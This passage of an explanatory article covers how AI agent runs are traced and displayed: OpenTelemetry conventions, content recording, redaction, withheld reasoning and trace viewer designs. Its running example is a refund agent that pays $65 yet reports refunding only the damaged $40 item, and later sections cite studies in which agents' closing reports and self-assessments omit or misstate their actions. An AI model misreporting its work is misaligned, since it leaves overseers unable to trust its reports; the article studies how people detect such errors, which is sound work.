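Version 1.38 added an event for recording the result when an evaluator, such as a program or another model, scores a model's output. The event holds the evaluation's name, a score, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. Wang points out that OpenTelemetry provides a place for the result but doesn't perform the evaluation.

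Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including attributes for the method, session and protocol version. To avoid duplicate spans, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to the agent instrumentation's span for a tool call if one already exists. Otherwise, it creates a span with a name like `tools/call issue_refund`. A developer who searches for spans named `execute_tool issue_refund` would miss that span, so she should search by `gen_ai.operation.name` and `gen_ai.tool.name`, which are the same in both cases.

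Version 1.40 added the `retrieval` span and separate counts for cached tokens. Version 1.41 split `invoke_agent` into one definition for remote agents and another for local ones, required each tool span's name to include the tool's name, and added `invoke_workflow`. The contributor wrisa (2026), who submitted `invoke_workflow` in January, explained that it came from a broader proposal about sessions and workflows.

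OpenTelemetry (2026) then created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions on 5 May, and the definitions moved there in version 1.42 of the main conventions. Wang dates the move to June and says it allows the generative AI conventions to develop on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, directs readers to the new repository and says the old page is no longer maintained.

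### Are the conventions stable?

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are probably not yet stable. In April, OpenTelemetry's pages for model and agent spans were marked "Development", which means that names and structures may still change. A later edition that already included `invoke_workflow` kept that status. In November, the registry marked all 50 current attributes as "Moved" and none as "Stable". "Moved" gives the location of a definition but doesn't indicate whether it is final. The best dated evidence for the new repository is Wang's article, which reports that it was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. A release could have followed.

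Developers should check names against OpenTelemetry's own pages, because secondary accounts can get them wrong. For example, Business Tech Navigator, a technology site, describes `gen_ai.system` as a root span, but it is a deprecated attribute. The site also uses the name `gen_ai.model.name`, which is not in OpenTelemetry's registry.

Developers can still use the conventions. Greptime thinks the core concepts have settled and calls building on them a reasonable bet, while Wang advises tracking the version. Both companies sell products that work with these names, so they have a reason to encourage adoption, but neither claims the names are final.

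### When versions differ

OpenTelemetry tried to keep changes from breaking existing dashboards. Instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier should continue to emit the old names by default. A developer who wants the new ones sets an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from its surroundings:

```
OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN=gen_ai_latest_experimental
```

Trace viewers may therefore receive both sets of names for a long time. OpenClaw, for example, records the provider as `gen_ai.system` by default and as `gen_ai.provider.name` only if a developer opts in. Coralogix, an observability company, includes the opt-in setting in its instructions for tracing calls to Anthropic's models.

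Suppose the shop's viewer groups runs by `gen_ai.provider.name`, but the refund agent still emits `gen_ai.system`. The agent's runs will be missing from their provider's group, even though their traces are complete. If the developer opts in to the new names, the agent stops emitting the old ones, so its later runs will be missing from any chart that depends on `gen_ai.system`.

The setting also selects the latest version that each piece of instrumentation supports, rather than a fixed version. Two services with the same setting can therefore emit different names if one has an older library.

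A viewer can accept both names, or the operator can translate them before the spans reach the viewer. Renaming the key is sometimes not enough. The registry's value for the company xAI is `xai` under `gen_ai.system` but `x_ai` under `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a translator that copied the value unchanged would split the company's calls into two groups. Translating old conversations is harder because the software has to collect separate message events into correctly ordered lists.

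### OpenInference

OpenInference also builds on OpenTelemetry's spans, but it has its own names for what they contain. Where OpenTelemetry has operations, OpenInference has span kinds, which it stores in the attribute `openinference.span.kind`. These are unrelated to `CLIENT` and `INTERNAL`. The two vocabularies match only in part:

| Step | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | `chat` | `LLM` |
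| Tool call | `execute_tool` | `TOOL` |
| Agent at work | `invoke_agent` | `AGENT` |
| Search for documents | `retrieval` | `RETRIEVER` |
| Link between steps of an application | No exact match | `CHAIN` |
| Reordering of search results | No listed operation | `RERANKER` |
| Check on an input or output | No listed operation | `GUARDRAIL` |
| Evaluation | An event | `EVALUATOR` |

In OpenInference, span 10 would have the kind `TOOL` and the attribute `tool.name` set to `issue_refund`. The arguments would be in `input.value` and the result in `output.value`. OpenInference uses these two attributes for every kind of step, so a simple viewer can show a span's input and output without checking its type. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, a viewer has to look for messages on a model call and for arguments and a result on a tool call.

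*OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), a guide from the observability company Honeycomb, explains how to convert names from OpenInference and from OpenLLMetry, a set of instrumentation libraries, into the `gen_ai` names. The Collector converts them before the spans reach a viewer, so an operator can set up the conversion once instead of in every application.

Some differences will remain after conversion. OpenInference has a single `llm.model_name`, so a converter has to treat it as either the model that the agent requested or the one that replied. A `GUARDRAIL` span has no matching operation, so the converter has to add one or drop the distinction.

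### Who uses the names

Cloudflare, which runs agents on its network, has adopted much of the vocabulary. In Cloudflare's *Tracing*, each turn of an agent produces an `invoke_agent` span, which contains `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool calls. Cloudflare stores the agent's name, its identifier and the conversation's identifier under the `gen_ai` names, and puts other values that developers add under names that begin with `cloudflare.agents`. Its traces also include approval requests, which have no operation in the registry. In the refund run, an approval span could record whether anyone approved the $65, but another company's viewer might not recognise it.

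Honeycomb (2026) announced in May that it had built version 1.40 of the conventions into its platform. Its agent view requires an agent name and a conversation identifier on agent spans, whereas OpenTelemetry requires them on an `invoke_agent` span only when they are available. A trace could therefore follow the conventions and still lack what Honeycomb needs to group its spans into a conversation.

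Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, also presents the conventions as the basis of its agent monitoring. But Sentry's *AI agent observability* uses `gen_ai.request` as the operation for a model call, while the registry has `chat` and no value called `request`. Its example spans still follow the naming rule, with names like `chat` followed by a model name.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code can export counts and events, and optionally traces, which are in beta. In October 2026, the company added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that this export launched in public beta and covers the Messages API (the interface for calling the models), Claude Managed Agents and the company's programming libraries. Developers can send these traces to the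 observability tools they already use.

Spans exported in OpenTelemetry's format may still need changes before a particular viewer can use them. Fiddler, another monitoring company, accepts Claude Code's traces directly but maps them to its own names. It also warns that Claude Code's spans leave out the model's replies and the inputs and outputs of tools. If the refund agent exported spans like these, a reader would see `issue_refund` in the trace but not the 65.

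There is less evidence that OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, have adopted the conventions themselves. The registry has the provider values `openai` and `mistral_ai`, and Greptime rates OpenTelemetry's instrumentation for OpenAI's Python library as the most mature of its kind. These let developers record calls to the companies' models under the shared names, but they don't show that either company emits such spans from its own products.

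Every agent framework also needs its own instrumentation, which someone has to update as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the instrumentation. They use Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for managing conventions, to check the spans that the instrumentation emits. Engineers review the plan and the finished code.

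### Agreement on names and agreement on meaning

Wang distinguishes two kinds of compatibility. Two systems that use the same format can exchange spans, but to interpret them the same way they must also agree on what the attributes mean. They can disagree about much of that meaning even when every attribute name is correct.

A token count can be wrong and still pass a check of names and types. Suppose a model reads 1,000 new tokens and 4,000 cached ones. The conventions require `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` to be 5,000, with the 4,000 cached tokens also recorded in a separate attribute. Some providers report the new and cached counts separately, so instrumentation that copies only the first would record 1,000. A viewer that adds the cached tokens to a total that already includes them would show 9,000.

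Definitions can also be ambiguous. The attribute `gen_ai.tool.type` separates a "function", which the client's code runs with arguments the agent supplies, from an "extension", which calls outside systems from the agent's side. `issue_refund` takes arguments from a model, runs in the shop's code and calls an outside payment provider. The span above records it as a function, but another developer could reasonably record it as an extension.

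Evaluation scores have the same problem. According to the registry, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so the conventions include a separate human-readable label. Even a clear label's meaning depends on what the evaluator measured. An evaluator that rates only the relevance of the agent's last message might well mark "I refunded the damaged item" as relevant because it answers the request.

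No attribute in the registry records whether the agent did what the user asked. A finish reason of `stop` means that the model ended its reply normally, and a span's status shows only whether the operation raised an error. The evaluation event comes closest, because an operator could define an evaluation called `request_met` and store a "fail" for the refund run, but a person or program would first have to compare the $65 with the $40. The operator could also store the employee's own verdict, but the employee has seen only the agent's closing message and would probably answer "pass".

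## Which contents are stored and who may see them

An operator can leave the contents of a run out of its trace, store them on the spans, or store them somewhere else and put a reference on the span. For span 10 of the refund run, the three options might look like this:

```
1. No contents
   gen_ai.tool.name              issue_refund

2. Contents on the span
   gen_ai.tool.name              issue_refund
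   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"order": 1042, "amount": 65}

3. Contents stored elsewhere
   gen_ai.tool.name              issue_refund
   shop.contents_ref             refunds/run-7/span-10.json
```

With the first option, nobody can learn from the trace that the agent paid $65. With the second, anyone who can open the trace can read the amount. With the third, a reader needs access to both the trace and the other store.

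By default, OpenTelemetry doesn't record contents, because they are expensive to store, regulations may restrict how a company keeps them, and a company may want to give different people access to operational data and to user data. It considers recording contents directly on spans best for settings such as test environments, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing contents elsewhere and recording references to them on the spans.

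The third option uses an invented key, `shop.contents_ref`, because in April 2026 OpenTelemetry had not yet defined a common way to record such references. A general-purpose viewer would display the path as plain text and would not fetch the file. OpenTelemetry also recommends running the code that uploads contents whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the shop could still have the full text of a run after discarding its trace.

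### Defaults in different products

Defaults can differ even between agent frameworks documented by the same company. Cloudflare describes two, Think and Flue, that both produce traces automatically. Think leaves out messages and tool data unless the developer turns them on, while Flue stores messages, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results unless the developer turns them off. With these defaults, the refund run would produce much the same tree in both, but only Flue's would contain the 65.

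Claude Code exports nothing until someone configures it. According to Anthropic, it then records the length of each prompt and reply but not the text, and it omits tool arguments and results. Its event records also replace the name of any tool on a user-added MCP server with `mcp_tool`, so the event for a call to a tool named `issue_refund` on such a server would not show that the agent had issued a refund. OpenClaw also omits contents by default and exports request identifiers only as hashes.

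OpenAI turns tracing on by default for new sessions on its agent platform, and its viewer shows inputs, outputs and tool arguments. If an organisation sets up its own collector, Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook send it prompts and tool data for every turn.

| Product | Prompts and replies by default | Tool arguments and results by default |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Omitted | Omitted |
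| Flue | Stored | Stored |
| Claude Code | Lengths only | Omitted |
| OpenClaw | Omitted | Omitted |
| OpenAI's agent platform | Stored | Stored |

Turning off one kind of content may not remove a value from the trace. In OpenTelemetry's format, the messages of a model call include any tool calls and their arguments. If all contents were recorded, the value 65 would appear in the output of span 9, the arguments of span 10, and the input messages of spans 11 and 13. Turning off only tool arguments would remove the copy in span 10 and leave the other three.

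### Redaction, truncation and hashing

Redaction removes selected text or replaces it with a placeholder. For example, the shop might replace customers' email addresses with `[EMAIL]`. A reader could still find the wrong refund amount, but could not check whether `send_email` used the right customer's address.

A redaction rule has to cover every copy of the text it is meant to hide. When a user turns on prompt recording, Claude Code puts the text of each prompt event in two attributes, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, and Anthropic warns that a rule based on attribute names must list both. Redaction can also make automatic checks misleading. Fiddler can score the safety of Claude Code's prompts, but if prompt recording is off, its evaluator scores the word `<REDACTED>` instead. A dashboard could then show a safety score for every prompt even though the evaluator received none of their text.

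Some operators need redaction just to get their traces into the viewer. CNOE (2026), an open-source project for platform engineers, had agents whose spans reached 5 to 20 megabytes each. Its Langfuse server accepted only about one megabyte per request by default and rejected larger batches, so operators saw no traces. Leaving out all contents would have made the spans small enough, but CNOE thought this would defeat the purpose of a viewer. It decided to remove only the text of its skills, which are instruction files for the agents. This would also keep sensitive instructions out of the trace store.

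Truncation keeps part of a long value and discards the rest. Once a user has turned on the recording of contents, Claude Code cuts most long values at 60 kilobytes by default. It adds a marker and the original length to truncated tool outputs, so a reader can tell that something is missing. Agents can easily exceed such a limit. In the 97-second turn that OpenAI documents, the main agent read 126,390 tokens over six model calls, or about 21,000 per call. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 84 kilobytes per prompt.

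Anyone who relies on the last model call, such as span 13, to summarise a run may miss later steps if the tool truncates long prompts. In a run much longer than the refund, a tool that kept only the first 60 kilobytes of the prompt would preserve the request but might cut off the payment. Cloudflare warns that its traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation", partly because it may truncate long messages and tool results.

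Hashing hides a value, but short values are easy to recover. There are only 10,000 possible amounts from $0.01 to $100.00, so a program could hash them all and find the one that matches. Anthropic says it exports the hash of an organisation's Claude Code settings only on request because someone could recover the settings, if they are short, by hashing guesses. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this unless the attacker has the key.

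Hashes can still be compared. If the shop hashed each sum of money separately and in the same format, a program could detect that the amount in span 10 did not match the damaged item's price in span 3, but not whether the agent had paid too much or too little. If the shop hashed the whole set of arguments together, the program couldn't compare the amounts at all.

### Retention periods

Traces also expire. Cloudflare keeps them for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. If the shop's accountant notices the missing $25 at the end of the month, the trace may already be gone.

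An operator can export traces to a store that keeps them longer, but has to set this up before they expire. Keeping contents longer also means keeping customers' personal data longer. An operator could compromise by deleting prompts after a week and keeping the arguments of payment calls for a year, since a refund amount takes little space and is the value someone is most likely to question later.

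### Reasoning that providers withhold

Even an operator who records everything may lack the model's full reasoning, because some providers don't return it. Reasoning models write intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that models such as GPT-5.5 can also do this between tool calls. The refund agent's model might have considered both 40 and 65 in its chain of thought before it requested the payment in span 9.

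Anthropic returns at most a summary of a model's reasoning. The response also includes a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the agent's code sends back unchanged in later calls. A developer can choose to omit the summary, and some models omit it by default. The blogger McCanna inspected the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his disk and found a signature of 600 characters but no readable reasoning. He reports that only customers with an enterprise agreement can get the full text, and he cautions against promising anyone an audit trail.

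OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows users reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". In 2025, Anthropic gave preventing misuse as its reason for summarising reasoning. Summaries may also be missing. JD42 reported on OpenAI's forum in 2026, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that requests for a short summary were coming back empty. This is one user's report, but it shows why a trace viewer should distinguish cases where reasoning is missing from cases where the model did not reason.

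Anthropic charges for the full reasoning rather than the visible summary, so the output token count on a span may be much larger than the visible text accounts for. A developer can tell from the difference that the model reasoned at length, but not what it considered.

The encrypted text also limits what developers can do with a redacted trace. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that for some accounts its API would reject a request if anything before an earlier block of reasoning had changed. A developer continuing a run from a redacted copy would have to leave out any reasoning that came after a redaction.

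Developers can get the raw chain of thought from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. But *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells them not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful text or reveal the developer's instructions to the model.

For the employee, missing reasoning is probably less serious than missing arguments. He can reject the refund without knowing why the model chose the larger sum. The developer has more use for the reasoning because she has to prevent the mistake from happening again.

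### Who can open a trace

Traces are usually stored in the account of the company that built or runs the agent. On OpenAI's platform, they appear in the dashboard of the developer's project. To export them, a developer needs an API key with permission to read the project's traces, and OpenAI must have enabled export for the organisation. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the tracing view for Claude Managed Agents to developers and administrators.

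These limits are reasonable because one project may contain thousands of people's runs, and a trace may include a customer's home address or a password that a tool returned by mistake. If the shop gave its employee an ordinary login to the viewer, he could probably also read his colleagues' requests and other customers' orders.

The shop could show him only his own runs, but it would first have to identify them. Anthropic says its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, labels each event with the credential that the application uses to call Claude. If one application serves the whole shop, every run has the same label. A developer can add the employee's identity to each request, but she also has to build a page that checks who is asking and displays only that person's traces.

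Several products offer a complete history or export, but mainly to developers. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns every turn, message, model call and action of a session as structured data for an observability tool. Cloudflare's dashboard has a Session replay view that shows the recorded conversation and tool calls, but only the contents the developer chose to store. Anthropic's Office add-ins can send full records to a collector that belongs to the organisation rather than to the person who typed the prompt.

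Claude Code is an exception because it runs on the user's own machine and saves its sessions there, so a programmer who delegates a task to it can open the log without asking anyone. The refund agent runs on the shop's servers, so the shop's employee has no such file.

If the shop stored contents separately, it could let him read the arguments and results of his own runs without giving him access to system instructions, other people's data or the whole viewer. OpenTelemetry mentions separate access controls as an advantage of external storage, but the shop would have to write the access rules itself.

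### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. A refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Because Cloudflare keeps logs for only seven days, they would have to be exported to meet this requirement.

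These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

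A log can meet these requirements without being a trace that an end user could read. Article 12 sets out what logs are for but does not require spans, prompts or a display. It lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, timestamps and event codes might be enough if they serve the stated purposes. The Act lets authorities request a provider's logs, but its logging articles give no such right to the person who delegated the task.

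## How trace viewers display a run

A trace viewer can display the 13 spans of the refund run in several ways. Trees, waterfalls and lanes need only the spans' names, times and identifiers, so a viewer can draw them even if the operator has turned off content recording. A transcript also needs the contents. In the examples below, the shop records them.

### Span trees

A viewer uses the parent identifiers to build a span tree, which quickly shows which agent carried out a step. In the refund run, `search_policy` is under `policy_checker`, so a developer can see that the sub-agent, not the main agent, looked up the rules.

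The tree of a long run doesn't fit on a screen, so a viewer may close branches or group similar steps. OpenAI's documentation shortens the tree of its 97-second example by putting the main agent's six model calls on one line. The refund run, grouped in the same way and with invented durations, would look like this:

```
agent run                                   20.0 s
├── 5 model calls
├── sub-agent: policy_checker                8.0 s
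│   ├── 2 model calls
│   └── tool: search_policy                  3.0 s
└── 3 tools: get_order, issue_refund, send_email
```

This version hides the order of the steps, so a reader can't tell whether the agent consulted `policy_checker` before or after it paid the customer. The full tree keeps the order, but a viewer that opens one span at a time doesn't show the prices in span 3 next to the payment in span 10.

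The details of a span can also mislead someone who doesn't know the viewer. OpenAI's dashboard usually shows a tool's arguments in a panel called Call and its response in one called Result. For tools on an MCP server, the response is in Call, and Result can be empty. If `issue_refund` were such a tool, a reader who checked only Result might think it had returned nothing. The dashboard also includes the steps below an agent in that agent's duration, but leaves its sub-agents out of its token count. The main agent's 20 seconds would include `policy_checker`'s work, but its token count would not.

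OpenAI builds a trace only after the turn ends, and the agent's answer can appear first. An employee might read "I refunded the damaged item" before there is a trace to check it against.

### Timing waterfalls

A waterfall is a chart that a viewer computes from the start and end times of the spans. Each span is a horizontal bar whose position shows when the step began and whose length shows how long it took:

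```
                        0         5         10        15        20 s
 1  agent run           ████████████████████████████████████████
 2  model call 1        ████
 3  get_order               █
 4  model call 2             ████
 5  policy_checker               ████████████████
 6    model call                 ████
 7    search_policy                  ██████
 8    model call                           ██████
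 9  model call 3                                 ████
10  issue_refund                                     █
11  model call 4                                      ████
12  send_email                                            █
13  model call 5                                           █████
```

In this view, a developer can quickly see why the refund took 20 seconds. `policy_checker` took 8 of those seconds, and its longest steps were the search and the reply that followed.

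The waterfall is of little use for finding the wrong refund. It makes slow steps stand out, and viewers often mark failed steps in colour as well. The payment's status shows no failure, and its bar is among the three shortest on the chart. The bar would look the same if the agent had paid $40.

Adding up the durations in a trace can overstate how long the run took. The 13 bars total 48 seconds, although the run took 20, because each agent's bar includes the time spent on the steps below it. Steps can also overlap. In OpenAI's example, the two sub-agents took 24 and 21 seconds but ran partly at the same time.

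A waterfall shows such overlaps better than a tree does. Laminar's *Agent traces aren't backend traces. Stop reading them like they are* (2026), an article by the maker of an open-source viewer, gives the example of an agent that investigates a failing online checkout by starting three sub-agents at once, to read the logs, the metrics and the release history. Their bars begin at the same point on the time axis. If a bug had made the sub-agents wait for one another, the bars would form a staircase. A waterfall also shows gaps between a tool's result and the next model call, which may come from a retry or a queue that the developer didn't expect.

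### Transcripts

A transcript lists the contents of the model calls and tool calls in the order they happened. Laminar argues that it should be the normal way to read an agent's trace. An agent run is mostly text, and developers usually want to know why the agent called a certain tool at a certain point. In a tree, the model's reasoning is inside an attribute of the model call, so they have to open one span after another and remember what they read. Laminar's transcript puts the reasoning directly above the tool call that followed it and shows a one-line preview of each call's arguments.

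In this form, the refund run might take six lines:

| Span | Line in the transcript |
|---|---|
| 1 | Request to refund the damaged item in order 1042 and email the customer |
| 3 | `get_order`, order 1042: damaged item $40, undamaged item $25 |
| 5 | `policy_checker`: closed card |
| 10 | `issue_refund`, order 1042, amount 65: ok |
| 12 | `send_email`: sent |
| 13 | Final reply that the agent refunded the damaged item |

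The instruction, both prices and the payment now appear together, so they are easier to compare than in any other display of this run. Someone who reads the lines in order has a fair chance of noticing that 65 is too much.

But this run is short. Hutter and Pradel, who built a debugger for coding agents, cite measurements in which the average run used between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. In a transcript of that length, hundreds of lines could separate the prices from the payment. Laminar shortens long transcripts by collapsing each sub-agent into a card with its task and a preview of its answer. The card would hide any mistake that `policy_checker` made along the way until the reader opened it.

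Laminar still recommends the tree for problems with how spans nest, such as a tool whose own steps appear in the wrong place. It bases its argument for transcripts on experience with its own product, and the article reports no user tests. The argument is also weaker when the provider withholds the model's reasoning, because the transcript would then lack its most useful lines.

*Langfuse for Agents* (Blume, 2025) describes a plainer version, a log view that joins all the data in a trace into one scrolling page, which a developer can search with her browser's search function. She could find the payment by searching for "65", but she would have to suspect the amount already.

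Langfuse also lists the tools available to the model above each model call, and numbers the tool calls to match the list. This helps a developer check whether the model picked the wrong tool. In the refund run, the model picked the right tool but gave it the wrong amount. The list could still help the developer fix the agent, because she can open the definition of `issue_refund` and see that it accepts any amount.

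*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that splits the transcript into two columns, one for messages between the agent's code and the model and one for messages between the code and the tools. A language model summarizes each message in a sentence. Because every prompt repeats the previous one, the summarizing model also receives the preceding message and needs to describe only what changed. The reader can open the full text of any message or compare two prompts. The summaries make a long run much easier to skim, but an accurate summary can still omit details. For example, "The agent issues a refund for order 1042" would leave out the amount.

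### Graphs

In a graph, each step is a node, and arrows show how the steps are connected. Deciding where the arrows go is difficult because parent identifiers don't show which earlier results a step used. *AgentTrails* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing runs, notes that records of agent runs rarely contain these dependencies explicitly. The graph therefore depends on how the software infers them.

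Langfuse infers its graphs from timings and nesting, according to Blume, who considers them especially useful for runs with complicated loops. AgentTrails looks instead for evidence in the contents, such as a file name, a web address or another value that appears in one step's result and again in a later step's arguments. The two methods would give different graphs of the refund run, shown here without the model calls:

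```
Arrows from the order of the steps
  get_order ──> policy_checker ──> issue_refund ──> send_email

Arrows from repeated values
  request ──1042──> get_order
  request ──1042──> issue_refund        amount 65: no earlier source
```

The first graph looks the same as it would if the refund had been correct. The second contains a clue if `policy_checker`'s reply didn't mention an amount. The model got 65 by adding 40 and 25, so the value appears in no earlier result and no arrow shows where it came from. If the agent had refunded $40, an arrow would lead from `get_order` to `issue_refund`. But a missing arrow is easy to overlook, and many correct values also have no earlier source, such as a total that the user asked the agent to work out.

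A language model can also draw the arrows. In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a display for agents that do scientific research. The research agent reports each subtask after finishing it. A second model, the monitor, turns the report into a node and decides which earlier nodes it depends on. Ordinary code then rejects nodes whose parents don't exist and arrows that would form a loop. The graph grows while the agent works, and a user can select a node to see its description and the files it produced.

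Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology tried this on seven research tasks and judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 arrows in the graphs correct. Some of the errors matter despite their small number. The monitor sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look sequential. It also failed to connect some experiments to the final report that used them.

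The experts rated the display's usability at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for reading the raw conversations, logs and code. The comparison is not very reliable, because one of the ratings behind the lower average is 0.8, on a scale that is supposed to start at 1. The new display received its lowest rating, a 2, on the task with the most nodes, 23. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that runs with hundreds of nodes would need ways to collapse parts of the graph. They collected opinions about the display and did not test whether it helped anyone find a mistake in the research.

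Their graph also depends on what the research agent reports. If the refund agent reported its own work this way, the node for the payment might read "refunded the damaged item", the same sentence that misled the employee.

### Lanes for several agents

A lane display gives each agent its own row on a shared time axis. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents for the Agent Timeline* describes a view of this kind. It assigns spans to lanes by the agent's name and collects them by conversation identifier. In simplified form, the refund run would have two lanes:

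```
                  0         5         10        15        20 s
refund_agent      MMMMTMMMM................MMMMTMMMMTMMMMM
policy_checker             MMMMTTTTTTMMMMMM

M = model call    T = tool call    . = waiting for the sub-agent
```

The lanes show which agent was working at any moment and when one handed over to another. With ten sub-agents, a developer could quickly find the one holding up the rest. But the lanes don't show what the agents told each other, so they would look the same if `policy_checker` had recommended a full refund.

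This view groups spans by conversation, so it can include several traces. If the refund run had split into two traces, the view could show both, as long as their spans carried the same conversation identifier. If the sub-agent's spans lacked an agent name, they would appear under "Unknown". Honeycomb also asks developers to put the conversation identifier on any database query or outside request that an agent's action causes, so they can follow a problem beyond the agent.

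The view has a filter called "Show Failures Only" and counts the failures in each conversation. Both depend on the error status of the spans, so the refund run would have a count of zero, and a developer who used the filter to choose which conversations to read would miss it.

### What developers read in practice

Developers who use coding agents often don't read the trace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted while it worked, and the few who checked its actions only skimmed them. The developers noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Afterwards, they tended to treat the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, rely on passing tests, and spot-check summaries and changed files. When the subject was unfamiliar,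 some simply trusted the agent.

One exception was a developer who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' company, so habits elsewhere may differ. Habits may also have changed since 2025 as agents took on longer tasks.

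A larger survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also suggests that developers mostly check the result. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 63% compared the agent's code with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines. About half said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

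The agent's closing report is a poor substitute for its trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares the two in 5,851 recorded coding sessions and finds that the reports referred to only about one action in eleven. Leaving things out is often reasonable, since nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened. But the proportion was about the same in sessions where the user later had to correct the agent, so how much a report covered didn't indicate whether something had gone wrong.

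Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, including two product managers and two designers, for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) and found more interest in traces. Most reviewed a run after it finished, and some followed the steps of risky or ambiguous tasks as they happened. They doubted agents' summaries and wanted evidence of what the agents had done. They also complained that logs showed separate symptoms, such as a failed command, without showing how one step had led to another. These answers may be consistent with the habits of the 17 developers, since people can distrust a summary and still rely on it because checking the log takes too long.

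In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight agent builders about multi-agent systems. The builders first worked out how the whole run had gone, and some took notes or reconstructed the agents' plan by hand. They then looked for the step that had failed and read the steps around it to understand why. All eight found it tiring to understand the run as a whole. One often had to work out for herself whether the agents had done what they planned, because the log did not record it.

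### Do the displays help?

AgentStepper's two-column transcript improved people's understanding only slightly. Hutter and Pradel gave six computer science students and doctoral candidates AgentStepper and another six the raw logs. Both groups studied a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating the same edit, then answered 14 questions. The AgentStepper group scored 67% and the log group 64%. The difference was larger when participants had 12 minutes to examine a failed run and find the bug in the agent's code. Those with AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with logs in 2 of 12. In groups this small, two or three people could account for much of the gap.

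DiLLS, the viewer that Sheng and colleagues designed after their interviews, summarises a run at three levels. The top level shows the agents' plans and whether each part succeeded, the middle level shows the steps within each part, and the bottom level shows the log. The refund run might look like this:

| Level | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Activity | Refund the damaged item and email the customer: completed |
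| Action | Look up the order, check the policy, pay the refund, send the email: all completed |
| Operation | `issue_refund`, order 1042, amount 65: ok |

Twelve people who had built such systems used DiLLS on one failed run and a chronological log on another, with 20 minutes for each. In both runs, a group of agents had answered a research question incorrectly. With DiLLS, participants reported an average of 3.67 failures and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 2.25 failures and a confidence rating of 3.42 with the log. The summaries were particularly helpful for spotting bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a long log.

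Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so it isn't clear how many of the reported ones were real. All three people who examined the same case agreed on 58% of the failures found with DiLLS and 20% of those found with the log. This might mean that they were right more often with DiLLS, or that its summaries pointed them to the same places. The summaries can be wrong, because DiLLS gets much of its information by asking the agents to assess their own progress, and greater confidence would then be a drawback. One participant noticed that the agents had counted finding a web page as progress even though they had already found it under an earlier plan. An agent that believed it had refunded only the damaged item would probably mark that action as completed too.

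VibeTrace, a viewer by Yan and colleagues, divides a coding agent's run into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent. Each card contains a graph of the agent's actions. Icons show the type of action, larger nodes mark longer steps, and red nodes mark failed ones. Selecting a node shows the matching part of the conversation. Users can also restart the agent from an earlier node with new instructions.

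Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace's display and five using the output of OpenCode, the coding agent on which VibeTrace is built. The excerpts shown in each format differed between two groups of participants.

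| | VibeTrace | OpenCode's output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Mean time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s |

With this display, participants answered about one more question out of five correctly, on average, and took less than half the time they needed with a terminal log. Every participant used both formats, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result. This is good evidence that the display helps people understand short excerpts faster and more accurately.

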